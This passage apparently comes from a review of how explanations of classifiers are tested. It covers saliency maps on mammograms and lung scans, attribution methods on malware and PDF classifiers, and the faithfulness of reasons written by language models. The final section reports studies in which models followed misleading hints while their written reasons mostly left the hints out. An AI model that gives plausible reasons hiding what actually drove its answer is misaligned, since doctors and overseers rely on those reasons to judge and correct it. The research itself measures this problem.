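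A milder test is to retrain the same kind of network from a different random start, which produces a model that classifies about as well but has different weights. The researcher then compares the two models' maps of the same patient. For pneumothorax, the similarity between the maps ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, to 0.643 for XRAI. Two separately trained outline networks reached 0.976. When Arun and colleagues compared two different network designs, even XRAI's similarity fell to 0.487.

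As with stability, a method can score highly here by ignoring the model, and the fixed average mask would score a perfect 1. This may partly explain XRAI's lead, since XRAI failed the randomisation test. Two equally accurate models may also rely on different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ. Arun and colleagues accept that nothing requires the maps to match.

The variation still matters in practice, because the marked region on a mammogram could move when a hospital installs a retrained version of its software, even if the classification stays the same. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports a similar problem with chest radiographs. Across five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights, the overlap between maps and expert outlines varied substantially, although accuracy varied too.

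A map can change with the settings of the explanation method even when the model and the image stay the same. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 1,735 everyday photographs that all four of their classifiers had labelled correctly. LIME gave a different map when they reran it with another random seed, which determines the parts of the image it switches off. In a method that slides a grey patch over the image, the highlighted area grew with the size of the patch. The average accuracy of the maps over the whole set hid this variation, so a benchmark average could look steady even if the map for an individual woman changed from one run to the next.

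### Mammograms

In *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024) ran the Pointing Game on mammograms from three Turkish university hospitals. Half of the 2,992 women had cancer. Three breast radiologists worked together, using the pathology reports, to draw boxes around the tumours in both views of the breast. The team trained a classifier on mammograms from three quarters of the women and tested it on those from the other 748. The classifier detected 69% of the cancers, and 88% of its flags were correct.

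Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM intended to work better on images with several lesions, and Eigen-CAM is based on the dominant pattern in the network's last layer. The brightest point of the map fell within 15 pixels of a box in 41% of cases for Grad-CAM, 30% for Grad-CAM++ and 35% for Eigen-CAM, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The scores barely changed when Cerekci and colleagues counted only the cancers that the model had flagged correctly (0.41, 0.31 and 0.36). Grad-CAM's brightest point was still outside the tumour in about six out of ten of these cases. By subtraction, the maps hit the tumour nearly as often when the model failed to flag the cancer (roughly 0.41, 0.28 and 0.33). A radiologist therefore couldn't take a bright spot on a lump as a sign that the model had recognised it as cancer.

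The study's design probably made the maps look worse than necessary. The team shrank each image to 512 by 512 pixels, which reduced the last layer of their network to a grid of 16 by 16 cells. If the cropped image covers 16 cm of breast from top to bottom, each cell spans one centimetre of it.

The classifier also treated the two views of a breast as two colour channels of one photograph, so Grad-CAM produced a single map for both. A tumour often appears at different positions in the two views. If the boxes marking it in each view don't overlap, a single bright point can hit only one of them, and even an ideal map scored view by view would get 0.5. Cerekci and colleagues do not report how often the boxes overlapped, so it is unclear how far this lowered the scores.

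Other mammography studies have reported higher scores. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review by Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), cites two of them, both from 2025. Mellado and colleagues reported Pointing Game scores of 0.56 and 0.64 for two kinds of map. Camurdan and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps had an overlap ratio of 60 to 64% with the marked lesions. Camurdan's model was trained on small patches of the image, which may have made it focus on lesions. The studies used different images and measures, so the gap between 0.41 and 0.64 can't be attributed to the explanation method alone.

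### Lung scans

A lung scan is a stack of slices, so a map also has to pick out the right slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from three sets of 3D scans without knowing which model had produced them. The radiologist judged that 37 maps highlighted a slice containing the lesion and that none marked the lesion's core. This is a very poor result, even though it rests on one person's judgement and comes from a paper that used Grad-CAM as the comparison for its own alternative method.

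Even a map that highlights the right area may leave a radiologist unsure what it shows. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) studied this with a lung cancer classifier in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*. To make an occlusion map, researchers cover a small block of the scan, record how much the malignancy score changes, and repeat this across the scan. With blocks 4 pixels wide in a scan of 128 by 128 by 128, that takes 32,768 runs of the model. The method is slow, but it directly measures how covering part of the image changes the score.

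At a radiology conference in 2019, 36 radiologists looked at maps for 20 scans and described the highlighted regions in their own words. They marked 41 distinct areas. Everyone who marked an area agreed on what it was, such as a nodule or a blood vessel, in only five cases (12%).

Full agreement is a very strict standard, though. There were about 25 annotations per area, and if each had a 95% chance of using the usual label, all 25 would match only 28% of the time. The average rate of agreement was much higher, between 50% and 72% depending on the group of scans. The radiologists also saw only one slice of each scan, and a blood vessel in cross-section can look just like a nodule until the reader scrolls through the neighboring slices.

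Most of the areas on which the radiologists agreed almost completely were blood vessels, which are normal anatomy. Either the classifier was using vessels to predict malignancy or the map also highlighted areas that didn't affect the prediction, and we can't tell which from the radiologists' descriptions. In the three benign scans that the classifier had wrongly labelled malignant, most radiologists called the highlighted area a nodule. Knowing the classifier's prediction may have influenced them, but the map evidently gave them little reason to reject it.

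### How much testing mammography explanations have had

Pesapane and colleagues searched five databases for studies published between January 2015 and mid-January 2026 that explained a model's output on mammograms. They found 54 records and included 14 studies. Ten dealt with detecting cancer or classifying lesions, and four with predicting future cancer or disease outcomes. Six used models that were interpretable by design, five added saliency maps or other attributions afterwards, and three explained the contribution of individual features, for example with SHAP.

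The review ranks each study by the strongest test its explanations underwent. In five studies, the only test was visual plausibility, meaning the authors showed some maps or rankings and judged that they made sense. Seven studies measured the explanations on their own data, as Cerekci and colleagues did. Two checked them on data from elsewhere, though one did so only partly. None tested whether the explanations helped or misled radiologists.

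Judging maps by eye is still common in chest imaging too. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* (2026) compares maps visually with written descriptions of selected cases, and also measures how much the maps overlap the whole lung area. Low overlap can reveal that a model relies on something outside the lungs. But a map that highlighted both lungs entirely would score well without locating any disease.

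In the fuller of the two external checks, Moffett and colleagues (2025) tested a model that is interpretable by design. It classifies a lesion by comparing its parts with those of earlier cases. At other hospitals, the model still responded to the relevant parts of lesions, even where its accuracy on some tasks had fallen. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* found the opposite for glaucoma, an eye disease. The saliency maps agreed with medical criteria for glaucoma cases in the researchers' own images, but on images from elsewhere the agreement disappeared when accuracy dropped even slightly.

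The review probably misses some relevant work because it left out conference papers and preprints, where researchers often publish new explanation methods first. It also accounts for only 21 of the 22 papers read in full (14 included and 7 excluded). Neither problem is likely to change the overall picture much, since that would require the missing papers to include several reader studies.

### When a map misses the lesion

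Cerekci's results show that Grad-CAM gave a wrong explanation for about six in ten correct flags only if the model based those flags on the tumour. If it relied on something else, such as the printed hospital label in the earlier example, a faithful map would also miss the tumour.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found a model that relied on shortcuts. Like the developers of several published COVID-19 classifiers, they took radiographs of infected patients from scientific papers and websites and radiographs of uninfected patients from a single American hospital. The model could then use any difference between the two sources to tell the classes apart. It did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on radiographs from Spanish hospitals.

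Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted arrows, image edges, the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, and other places where radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19. Many of these maps would have failed the Pointing Game.

DeGrave and colleagues then checked the maps by experiment. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose or fell with the marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. They also moved the collarbone region to the top edge of the image, to mimic how patients in the positive images tended to be positioned, and the predicted odds rose.

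They conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use, but their evidence supports a slightly different conclusion. The maps suggested where to look for a shortcut, but only the swaps showed that the model was using one. Testing at a new hospital would not have been enough either, since some shortcuts, such as a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, can work there too.

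Diseases can act as shortcuts too. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to real chest radiographs that showed none. Radiologists judged about 93% of the edited images realistic. Existing classifiers then raised their scores for other diseases as well. In a large model called Ark+, for example, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

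The highlights in one classifier's saliency maps followed the added disease, not the place where the predicted disease would normally appear. A localisation test would count those maps as misses, but the rise in the scores indicates that they were faithful. The generator sometimes added more than the team had asked for, including an enlarged heart in 35 to 50% of the images for most diseases, so some of the extra scores may have been correct.

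An attribution can fall outside the tumour's box even when the model isn't using a shortcut. A breast cancer can thicken the skin or enlarge the lymph nodes in the armpit, and a model that uses these signs is using real evidence. The problem is greater for models that predict future cancer. Pesapane and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Klanecek and colleagues of how attributions change with the time until diagnosis. Up to about a year before diagnosis, the attributions clustered around spots that resembled lesions. Beyond three years, they reflected general features of the breast, such as density.

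That study used attribution methods to find out what the model relied on, so it isn't independent evidence that those methods were faithful. But its conclusion is reasonable on other grounds. A woman whose cancer appears four years from now will often have no visible tumour today, so a model that predicts the cancer must be using something else. A map that highlighted one distinct spot in her breast would probably be wrong, even though it would look more convincing than a diffuse map.

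A researcher has to change the image and watch the score to tell whether a map is unfaithful or the model relies on an unexpected region. Suppose a model gives a mammogram a score of 0.90, and the map highlights the armpit while the tumour is near the nipple. The researcher replaces the tumour with normal tissue from the same breast. If the score falls to 0.30, the model depended on the tumour and the map failed to show it. If the score only falls to 0.88, but replacing the armpit instead lowers it to 0.35, the map was faithful. If neither change alone makes much difference, either region may be enough to produce a high score, and the researcher has to replace both at once. Each replacement needs a control, such as DeGrave's random patches, because the editing itself can change the score.

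Cerekci and colleagues did not run such a test, so it is unknown how many of the misses they found came from unfaithful maps and how many from a classifier relying on a shortcut. The distinction may matter little to a radiologist reading one mammogram, because in both cases the bright spot directs her away from the cancer. It matters a great deal to the hospital, because an unfaithful map calls for a different explanation method, whereas a faithful map of a shortcut is a reason to stop using the classifier.

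## Tests of explanations on security classifiers

Security classifiers usually receive a file or a network connection as a list of features, many of them yes/no facts such as whether an Android app requests permission to send text messages. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) point out that such lists lack the spatial structure of images. If a saliency map on a mammogram is off by a few pixels, a radiologist can still look at roughly the right spot and judge what she sees, but the next entry in a feature list may be a completely different reason.

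The lists can also be extremely long. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations on an Android classifier that reads an app's instructions in sequence. Some apps had more than 500,000 instructions.

Researchers seldom have an agreed set of true reasons against which to check a security classifier's explanations, as they do when radiologists outline a tumour. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) used 4,741 malicious Android apps from 71 families, but experts had analysed only three apps from each family in depth, at most 213 in total. Even where expert analysis exists, it is hard to compare with an explanation. Li and Gadyatskaya (2024) note in *Position* that experts tend to mark a feature as important or unimportant, while an explanation may give it a score such as 0.6, and there is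 no agreed cut-off for counting a feature as important.

The reasons for a classifier's decisions can also go out of date, because malware authors change their malware to avoid detection. Warnecke and colleagues studied a PDF classifier that relied heavily on the presence of JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones. An attacker could leave the JavaScript out or disguise it.

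### Removing features and watching the score fall

Warnecke and colleagues propose six criteria for explanations in security.

| Criterion | A method meets it if |
|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | removing its top-ranked features makes the score fall quickly |
| Sparsity | it gives most features a share close to zero |
| Completeness | it produces a usable explanation for every possible input |
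| Repeatability (their "stability") | several runs on the same input give the same top features |
| Efficiency | it doesn't hold up an expert's normal work |
| Robustness | an attacker cannot detach the explanation from the classification |

They call the fourth criterion stability, but it concerns one unchanged file explained several times, not small changes to the file.

Descriptive accuracy puts a number on faithfulness:

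DA_k = f(x with its k top-ranked features set to 0)

Here f is the score for the class the model originally chose. Suppose a classifier starts every file at 0.05. It adds 0.40 if the file writes into other programs' memory, 0.25 if it starts automatically with Windows, 0.15 if it hides its extension, 0.10 if it has a high-entropy section, and nothing if it contains a web address. A file with all five features scores 0.95, and the classifier flags anything above 0.5. Explanation A ranks the features in the order just given. Explanation B ranks entropy first, then the web address, the hidden extension, starting with Windows, and writing into memory.

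| Features removed | Score, following A | Score, following B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The flag disappears after two removals when features are removed in A's order and after four in B's. The average score over the five removals is 0.22 for A and 0.58 for B, so A describes this classifier better. Researchers usually report the area under the falling curve, where lower values are also better. The test also works when features can substitute for each other, because each step removes another feature without restoring the earlier ones.

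The test cannot measure the importance of absent features, though, because their value is already 0 and setting it to 0 again changes nothing. In the PDF collection, 98% of harmless documents but only 21% of malicious ones had fonts, so a classifier might well flag a document partly because it has none. An explanation that correctly ranked the missing fonts first would get a worse score as a result.

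### Six methods on four classifiers

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published classifiers. The first examines an Android app's permissions, function calls and network addresses, the second examines 135 features of a PDF, and the third reads an app's raw instructions. The fourth looks for security flaws in snippets of C and C++ code.

The study used six methods to explain the classifiers' outputs. Gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) need access to the network's internals. LRP passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need only the classifier's outputs. LEMNA was built for security data.

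| Method | Android features | PDF features | Android instructions | Code flaws | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 1.000 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 1.000 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.318 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.306 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.314 |

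The middle four columns give the area under the descriptive accuracy curve, where lower is better. The last column gives the average share of top features that two runs on the same input have in common.

Integrated gradients did best on all three malware classifiers, with LRP close behind. On Android instructions, only these two methods found features whose removal made much difference. In every app from the GoldDream spyware family, they also picked out the same sequence of instructions, which an analyst could use to find part of the code that intercepts text messages and phone calls. On code flaws, LIME did as well as integrated gradients, perhaps because LIME works on whole words and symbols of code, whereas integrated gradients has to add up shares from the 200 numbers that represent each one.

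Gradients, integrated gradients and LRP follow a fixed calculation and always give the same explanation for the same file, so their repeatability score of 1.000 is little evidence of quality. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA use randomly altered copies of the input, and on average fewer than a third of their top features matched between runs. On Android instructions, LIME's runs shared 1.7% of their top 50, which is less than one instruction. These explanations changed without an attacker, even though the file and its classification stayed the same. LIME used only 500 altered copies, very few for an input of that length. More copies should reduce the variation but would take longer.

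Methods that rely on altered copies can also fail to explain anything. They work only if some of the copies switch class, and Warnecke and colleagues found that about 5% could be enough. Removing a few suspicious features often makes a malicious app look harmless, but removing features from a harmless app seldom makes it look malicious. Only 31% of the harmless apps in the first Android collection had at least 5% of their copies switch. For one of the apps below that level, SHAP gave every feature a share of zero. An analyst investigating why the classifier let an attack through could therefore get an empty explanation.

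The methods differ even more in speed. In the Android instruction test, LEMNA took 686 seconds to explain an average app, while integrated gradients took 0.027 seconds. At LEMNA's pace, the test server would need about 135 days to explain a typical week's 17,000 alerts.

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or LRP, and LIME where the network's internals are not available. Buyers of commercial products usually lack access to those internals, so they depend on the supplier to compute the better explanations. None of the six methods was rated good for robustness, because there were published attacks against five of them and nobody had tested the sixth, LEMNA.

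### LEMNA

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed *LEMNA* for two problems that LIME handles badly. Features in security data often depend on each other, and a classifier's boundary can curve sharply even close to the file in question. LEMNA replaces LIME's single weighted sum with a mixture of K sums:

f(x) = Σ πⱼ (βⱼ · x + εⱼ), for j = 1 to K

Each βⱼ is a set of feature weights, πⱼ is that set's share of the mixture, and εⱼ is random error. Several straight lines can fit a curve better than one. LEMNA also penalises differences between the weights of neighbouring features, which suits consecutive bytes of a program.

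Guo and colleagues report much higher fidelity for LEMNA than for existing methods on a malware classifier and on a network that finds where functions start in compiled code. Warnecke and colleagues instead found that LIME beat LEMNA on all four of their classifiers, including a rebuilt version of the PDF classifier from Guo's paper, although LEMNA beat SHAP on three. They also had to rebuild LEMNA, with K = 3, and other settings might narrow LIME's lead.

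LEMNA's penalty probably explains part of its poor result. The penalty pushes neighbouring weights to be similar, so a whole stretch of code gets credit together. In one malicious app, LRP gave more than a fifth of the maximum credit to each of 14 instructions, while LEMNA gave that much to each of 2,048. The penalty serves no purpose on permissions or PDF features, because their order is arbitrary, and Warnecke and colleagues set it so loosely there that it had little effect.

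### What disagreement between methods proves

Fan and colleagues applied five explanation methods to a single Android app that their classifier had labelled malicious. LIME scored the permission to read text messages as slightly supporting that label (0.011), while SHAP scored it as evidence against the label (−0.085). LEMNA ranked it first (0.255). Anchor and LORE produced if-then rules that had no conditions in common.

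Two explanations can give the same feature opposite signs and both be faithful to the classifier. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.5 to an app that can neither read nor send texts. It gives 0.1 to an app that can only read them, since many of those are backup tools, 0.7 to one that can only send them, and 0.9 to one that can do both. For an app with both permissions, removing the permission to read lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, therefore gives that permission +0.2, and so does LIME if it counts only the altered copies closest to the original app. SHAP averages that effect with the effect of adding the permission to an app that has neither, which lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1, so it gives (0.2 − 0.4)/2 = −0.1.

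Both numbers are correct. The +0.2 is how much the score would fall if this app no longer asked to read texts. The −0.1 is that permission's share of the total rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and the share for sending texts is +0.5. An analyst who sees only "read texts: −0.1" might wrongly infer that the permission makes this app look safer.

Chance could equally explain the conflict in Fan's app, especially as LIME's weight was close to zero. If two runs of LIME share only a third of their top features, comparing one run of LIME with one of SHAP reveals very little about the methods. Li and Gadyatskaya report that LEMNA, LORE and Anchor all scored below 0.5 in Fan's consistency test, on a scale from 0 to 1. An analyst should therefore run each method twice before drawing conclusions from a disagreement between them.

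Disagreement proves an error when both explanations estimate the same quantity. Two runs of SHAP on the same file, with the same choice of what "absent" means, should give each feature the same share of the score, so if they differ, at least one is wrong. When two explanations imply different predictions about the classifier, researchers can test those predictions. Warnecke and colleagues show a snippet of code that copies 100 characters into a space that holds 50. LIME highlights the copying command, while integrated gradients highlights an earlier command that fills the text with characters. A programmer would probably prefer LIME's answer, but finding out which command the network used requires removing each one and measuring how the score changes.

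Agreement between explanation methods can also mislead. *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023) compared the ten features that each of eight methods ranked highest for malicious PDFs. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, gave the same ten features in the same order. The two calculations are closely related, so the match adds little confidence in either explanation.

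The same team also explained an alert from a classifier that predicts the next event in a computer log from the previous ten. Three methods ranked the first event, a routine message about receiving data, as the most important, while others counted it against the alert. Integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion ranked a message about a process ending highest. All these methods explain which earlier events shaped the prediction. DeepAID instead explains what was abnormal about the outcome by finding the closest normal log. It identified the error that followed the ten events, where a normal log would have recorded a successful check.

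### Odd features and what they reveal

In Bhusal's PDF test, occlusion's top ten features included the time zone of the creation date and the number of US Letter-sized boxes, but not JavaScript. Bhusal and colleagues gave occlusion their lowest rating, yet it ranked third of eight methods for faithfulness across their tests. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the share an explanation gives a feature and the drop in the model's output when that feature changes.

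| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.777 |
| GradientSHAP (integrated gradients averaged over random baselines) | 0.746 |
| Occlusion | 0.676 |
| Gradient times input | 0.668 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.667 |
| LIME | 0.217 |
| SHAP | 0.171 |
| Gradient | 0.105 |

Bhusal and colleagues take this as a warning that bad explanations can get good numerical scores. It could also mean that occlusion accurately described a bad model. Warnecke and colleagues, using PDFs from the same source, found a creation time zone in 99.9% of malicious files and 85.5% of harmless ones. They also found that the Letter-sized boxes were among the features their classifier relied on. A later summary by Bhusal, Alam and colleagues (2024), *Poster: Evaluation of explanation methods in security applications*, leaves open whether the problem with such features comes from the model or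 from the explanation.

Warnecke and colleagues found similar quirks in all four of their datasets. The Android classifier counted use of a touchscreen, a launcher icon and internet access as signs that an app was harmless, though malicious apps often have these features too. The flaw detector gave weight to semicolons and brackets. As with the printed hospital label, such explanations help a developer more than the person handling the alert.

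Explanations can also be useful for tasks other than justifying alerts. Bhusal and colleagues tried to detect images that an attacker had subtly changed so that a classifier would mislabel them. They used two measures of how widely the gradient map's values were spread, and tested them on two sets of small images. The better measure for each set caught between 93% and 94% of the altered images, and fewer than 1% of its alarms were false. However, they had to pick a different cut-off for each set, and the method did not work for larger photographs. Integrated gradients, the most faithful method in their comparison, didn't separate altered from normal images well enough to be useful.

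### Do the earlier rankings still hold?

Shreekumar and colleagues compared explanation methods on malicious PDFs, phishing websites, two kinds of network attack data and Windows malware families. They ran LIME, SHAP and LEMNA twice with different random seeds and counted how many of the top ten features matched. On Windows malware, the overlap was 0.192 for LIME and 0.229 for SHAP, so about eight of the ten features changed between runs. On network intrusions, it was 0.419 for LIME and 0.532 for SHAP. LEMNA scored higher there, at 0.740, but it cannot handle more than two classes. Seven years after Warnecke's tests, methods based on random copies still give inconsistent results between runs, and they remain slow. SHAP took about 90 times as long as integrated gradients to explain the Windows files.

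The ranking by faithfulness is less settled. Shreekumar and colleagues used three tests. They randomised the top features to see whether the classification changed, randomised all the other features to see whether it stayed the same, and copied the top features into a sample of another class. Occlusion, which Warnecke and colleagues had not included, did best on the first test. This is expected because occlusion ranks features by how much changing them affects the score.

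Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) make this objection in general terms in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. A test that removes features may favour methods that make the same assumptions about removal. They propose measuring how well the top features predict the model's output across real data. This avoids impossible inputs, but a feature the model ignores can still predict the output if it closely tracks one the model uses, as tax tracked income in the bank example.

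The choice of measure can therefore change which explanation ranks best. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three ways of measuring faithfulness can each rank the same explanations differently. The most faithful explanations may also not be the most stable. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) turns files into several types of picture, trains networks on them and adds noise. The type with the most faithful Grad-CAM maps came seventh for stability, and the two most stable types scored poorly on faithfulness. This pattern may not hold for better classifiers, because even the most accurate network was right only 69% of the time, and the stability figures come from 50 samples for each type.

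The evidence on malware still favors integrated gradients over LIME and SHAP. Warnecke's preference for LIME over SHAP is less well supported, since SHAP's explanations were slightly more repeatable on all five of Shreekumar's datasets. Those datasets had between 38 and 135 features and included no source code, so they don't test the earlier results on very long inputs or on finding security flaws.

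Shreekumar and colleagues ran their comparison to introduce XSEC, a classifier that is interpretable by design. XSEC classifies by matching selected features against learned examples of each class, and its explanations come from the same matching. The explanations are identical on every run, as with any fixed calculation, and they did better than LIME and SHAP on the faithfulness tests. Shreekumar and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, but on PDFs it fell from 99.85% to 98.95%, a sevenfold rise in errors. XSEC wrongly flagged 7 in 1,000 harmless files, compared with 1 in 1,000 for their standard network, which is a serious drawback for a security centre that already has too many false alarms.

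For network intrusions, XSEC's explanations pointed to a number that limits how many steps a data packet can travel. The minimum value of this number was 31 in most harmless traffic and usually higher in attacks. Shreekumar and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern is specific to the dataset, because the number depends on the packet's route and the sending machine's settings. Even if the explanation is entirely faithful to the classifier, an analyst who used it to dismiss an alert on another network could let an attack through.

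## Tests of reasons written by language models

XSEC's explanation and its classification come from the same calculation, and methods such as SHAP at least calculate their numbers from the model's scores. A reason written by a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer. The model writes text one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. When a doctor asks it for a diagnosis and a reason, it writes both this way. Because medical texts often pair certain reasons with certain diagnoses, a model trained on them can write a plausible reason even if something else determined its answer.

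Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model takes its own earlier words as input, but it can still leave out the factors that most influenced the answer.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that gradient-based methods are nearly impossible to use on language models, because the models have billions of parameters and companies often keep them private. Researchers therefore change the question and check whether the answer changes.

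### Changing one fact in the case

Suppose a note describes a 63-year-old woman who has had nipple discharge for two weeks and whose aunt had breast cancer. A model must choose between an urgent referral and a routine appointment. Its answers vary from run to run, so a researcher asks it 100 times, then changes one fact in the note and asks it 100 times again.

| Change to the note | "Urgent" answers out of 100 | Reasons that cite this kind of fact |
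|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | – |
| Age 63 becomes 33 | 20 | 0% |
| Discharge becomes mild breast pain | 85 | 100% |
| Aunt had no cancer | 88 | 30% |

The model's answer depends on the patient's age, but the reason it gives is the symptom. A doctor who believed that reason would wrongly expect the same advice for a 33-year-old with the same discharge.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turn this comparison into a score. They measure a fact's effect by how far the answers shift when it changes:

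effect = Σ p′(y) ln[ p′(y) / p(y) ]

Here p(y) is the share of runs that give answer y to the original note, and p′(y) is the share after the change. The effect for age is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. It is 0.01 for the symptom and 0.002 for the aunt. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the facts' effects and how often the reasons cite them. A score near 1 means the reasons mostly cite the facts that affect the answer, and 0 means no relation. The invented model scores about −0.73.

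Two facts may each be enough for the answer, as in the max example. Changing only one at a time then leaves the answer the same, so a reason that correctly cites both looks unfaithful.

### Results on medical exam questions

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that written reasons can hide a model's social bias. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the type of explanation. Results from other fields therefore can't be assumed to apply to medicine.

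Matton and colleagues tested language models on 30 patient cases from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. GPT-4o identified the facts in each case and rewrote the case with one of them missing, and the team collected 50 answers to each version. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 for faithfulness, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. With so few cases, the 90% intervals were wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude, for example), so the study doesn't establish which model was most faithful. It does suggest that the reasons were loosely connected to what drove the answers.

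One case concerned a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids. Claude was asked for the best long-term treatment. Its answer depended most on her mental state when she arrived (an effect of 0.32), but it never mentioned this in its reasons. In nearly all of them, it mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were only 0.07 and 0.10.

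Two later studies removed each fact the model cited and counted how often the answer changed. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each reasoning step had to quote words from the question, and the team blacked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six other models on 150 questions. Removing a cited concept changed the answer in 23.3% of cases overall, 19.2% for symptoms and 31.8% for anatomical findings.

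These percentages probably make the reasons look less faithful than they are, because exam questions tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One of Afolabi's examples describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. A model could still reach the right diagnosis with any one of these clues removed. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence.

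Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed the answer less often when the answer was correct (21.2% of cited concepts) than when it was wrong (39.8%). They suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them. But an unsure model may change its answer after any edit, or by chance. The scores were highest where a model's answers already varied between runs of the unchanged question, and the measure doesn't subtract changes that would have happened without the removal.

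In the paper's worked example, about a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate, two of the three concepts said to have driven the answer, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", are the model's own conclusions. Neither appears in the paper's summary of the case, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

Their finding about repeated runs is easier to interpret. When a model answered the same question twice, its answers usually matched, but the concepts it cited overlapped by only 3% to 14% on average. Some of this difference may be in wording. Still, a doctor who asked again would often get the same diagnosis with different reasons, much as an analyst who reruns LIME gets a different list of features.

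### Hints that change the answer but not the reason

Instead of removing information, Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT still chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude's reasons mentioned the wrong hint in about half of cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. This is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the removal tests provide, because the answers did change and the researchers knew which sentence had changed them.

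Expert ratings would not have revealed this, because they measure only how plausible a reply is. In a separate part of the study, five physicians rated the same three models' replies to 30 real patient questions and flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings.

The measured disclosure rate also depends on which text the researcher reads. Many recent models write out long reasoning and then a separate, shorter answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 such models. Only the reasoning mentioned the hint in 55.4% of cases, the answer mentioned it in about a third, and neither did in 11.8%. If a hospital showed doctors only the answer, they would therefore miss most of the disclosures.

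Researchers disagree about how much it proves when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) states one position in its title and cites a reply arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Every reason leaves something out, and what remains may be accurate. But a doctor who reads "the rash and fever suggest measles" still needs to know whether the model would have answered differently without a colleague's guess in the notes.

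### Models that read scans

Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether the chain of thought affects the answers of LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two medical vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They took the reasoning a model had written about a scan, changed one clinical detail, such as whether a mass was present, and had the model continue from the edited text to an answer. The answer changed to fit the edit in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. Rewording the text without changing its meaning had little effect.

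So the written reasoning often helps determine the answer. But the models followed a false description even though they still had the unchanged scan as input. The test does not show that the text reports what the model found in the scan.

Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026), in *RadAgent*, applied the hint test to models that write reports on chest CT scans. They used a measure from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues:

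F = P(the text acknowledges the hint | the hint changed the prediction to match it)

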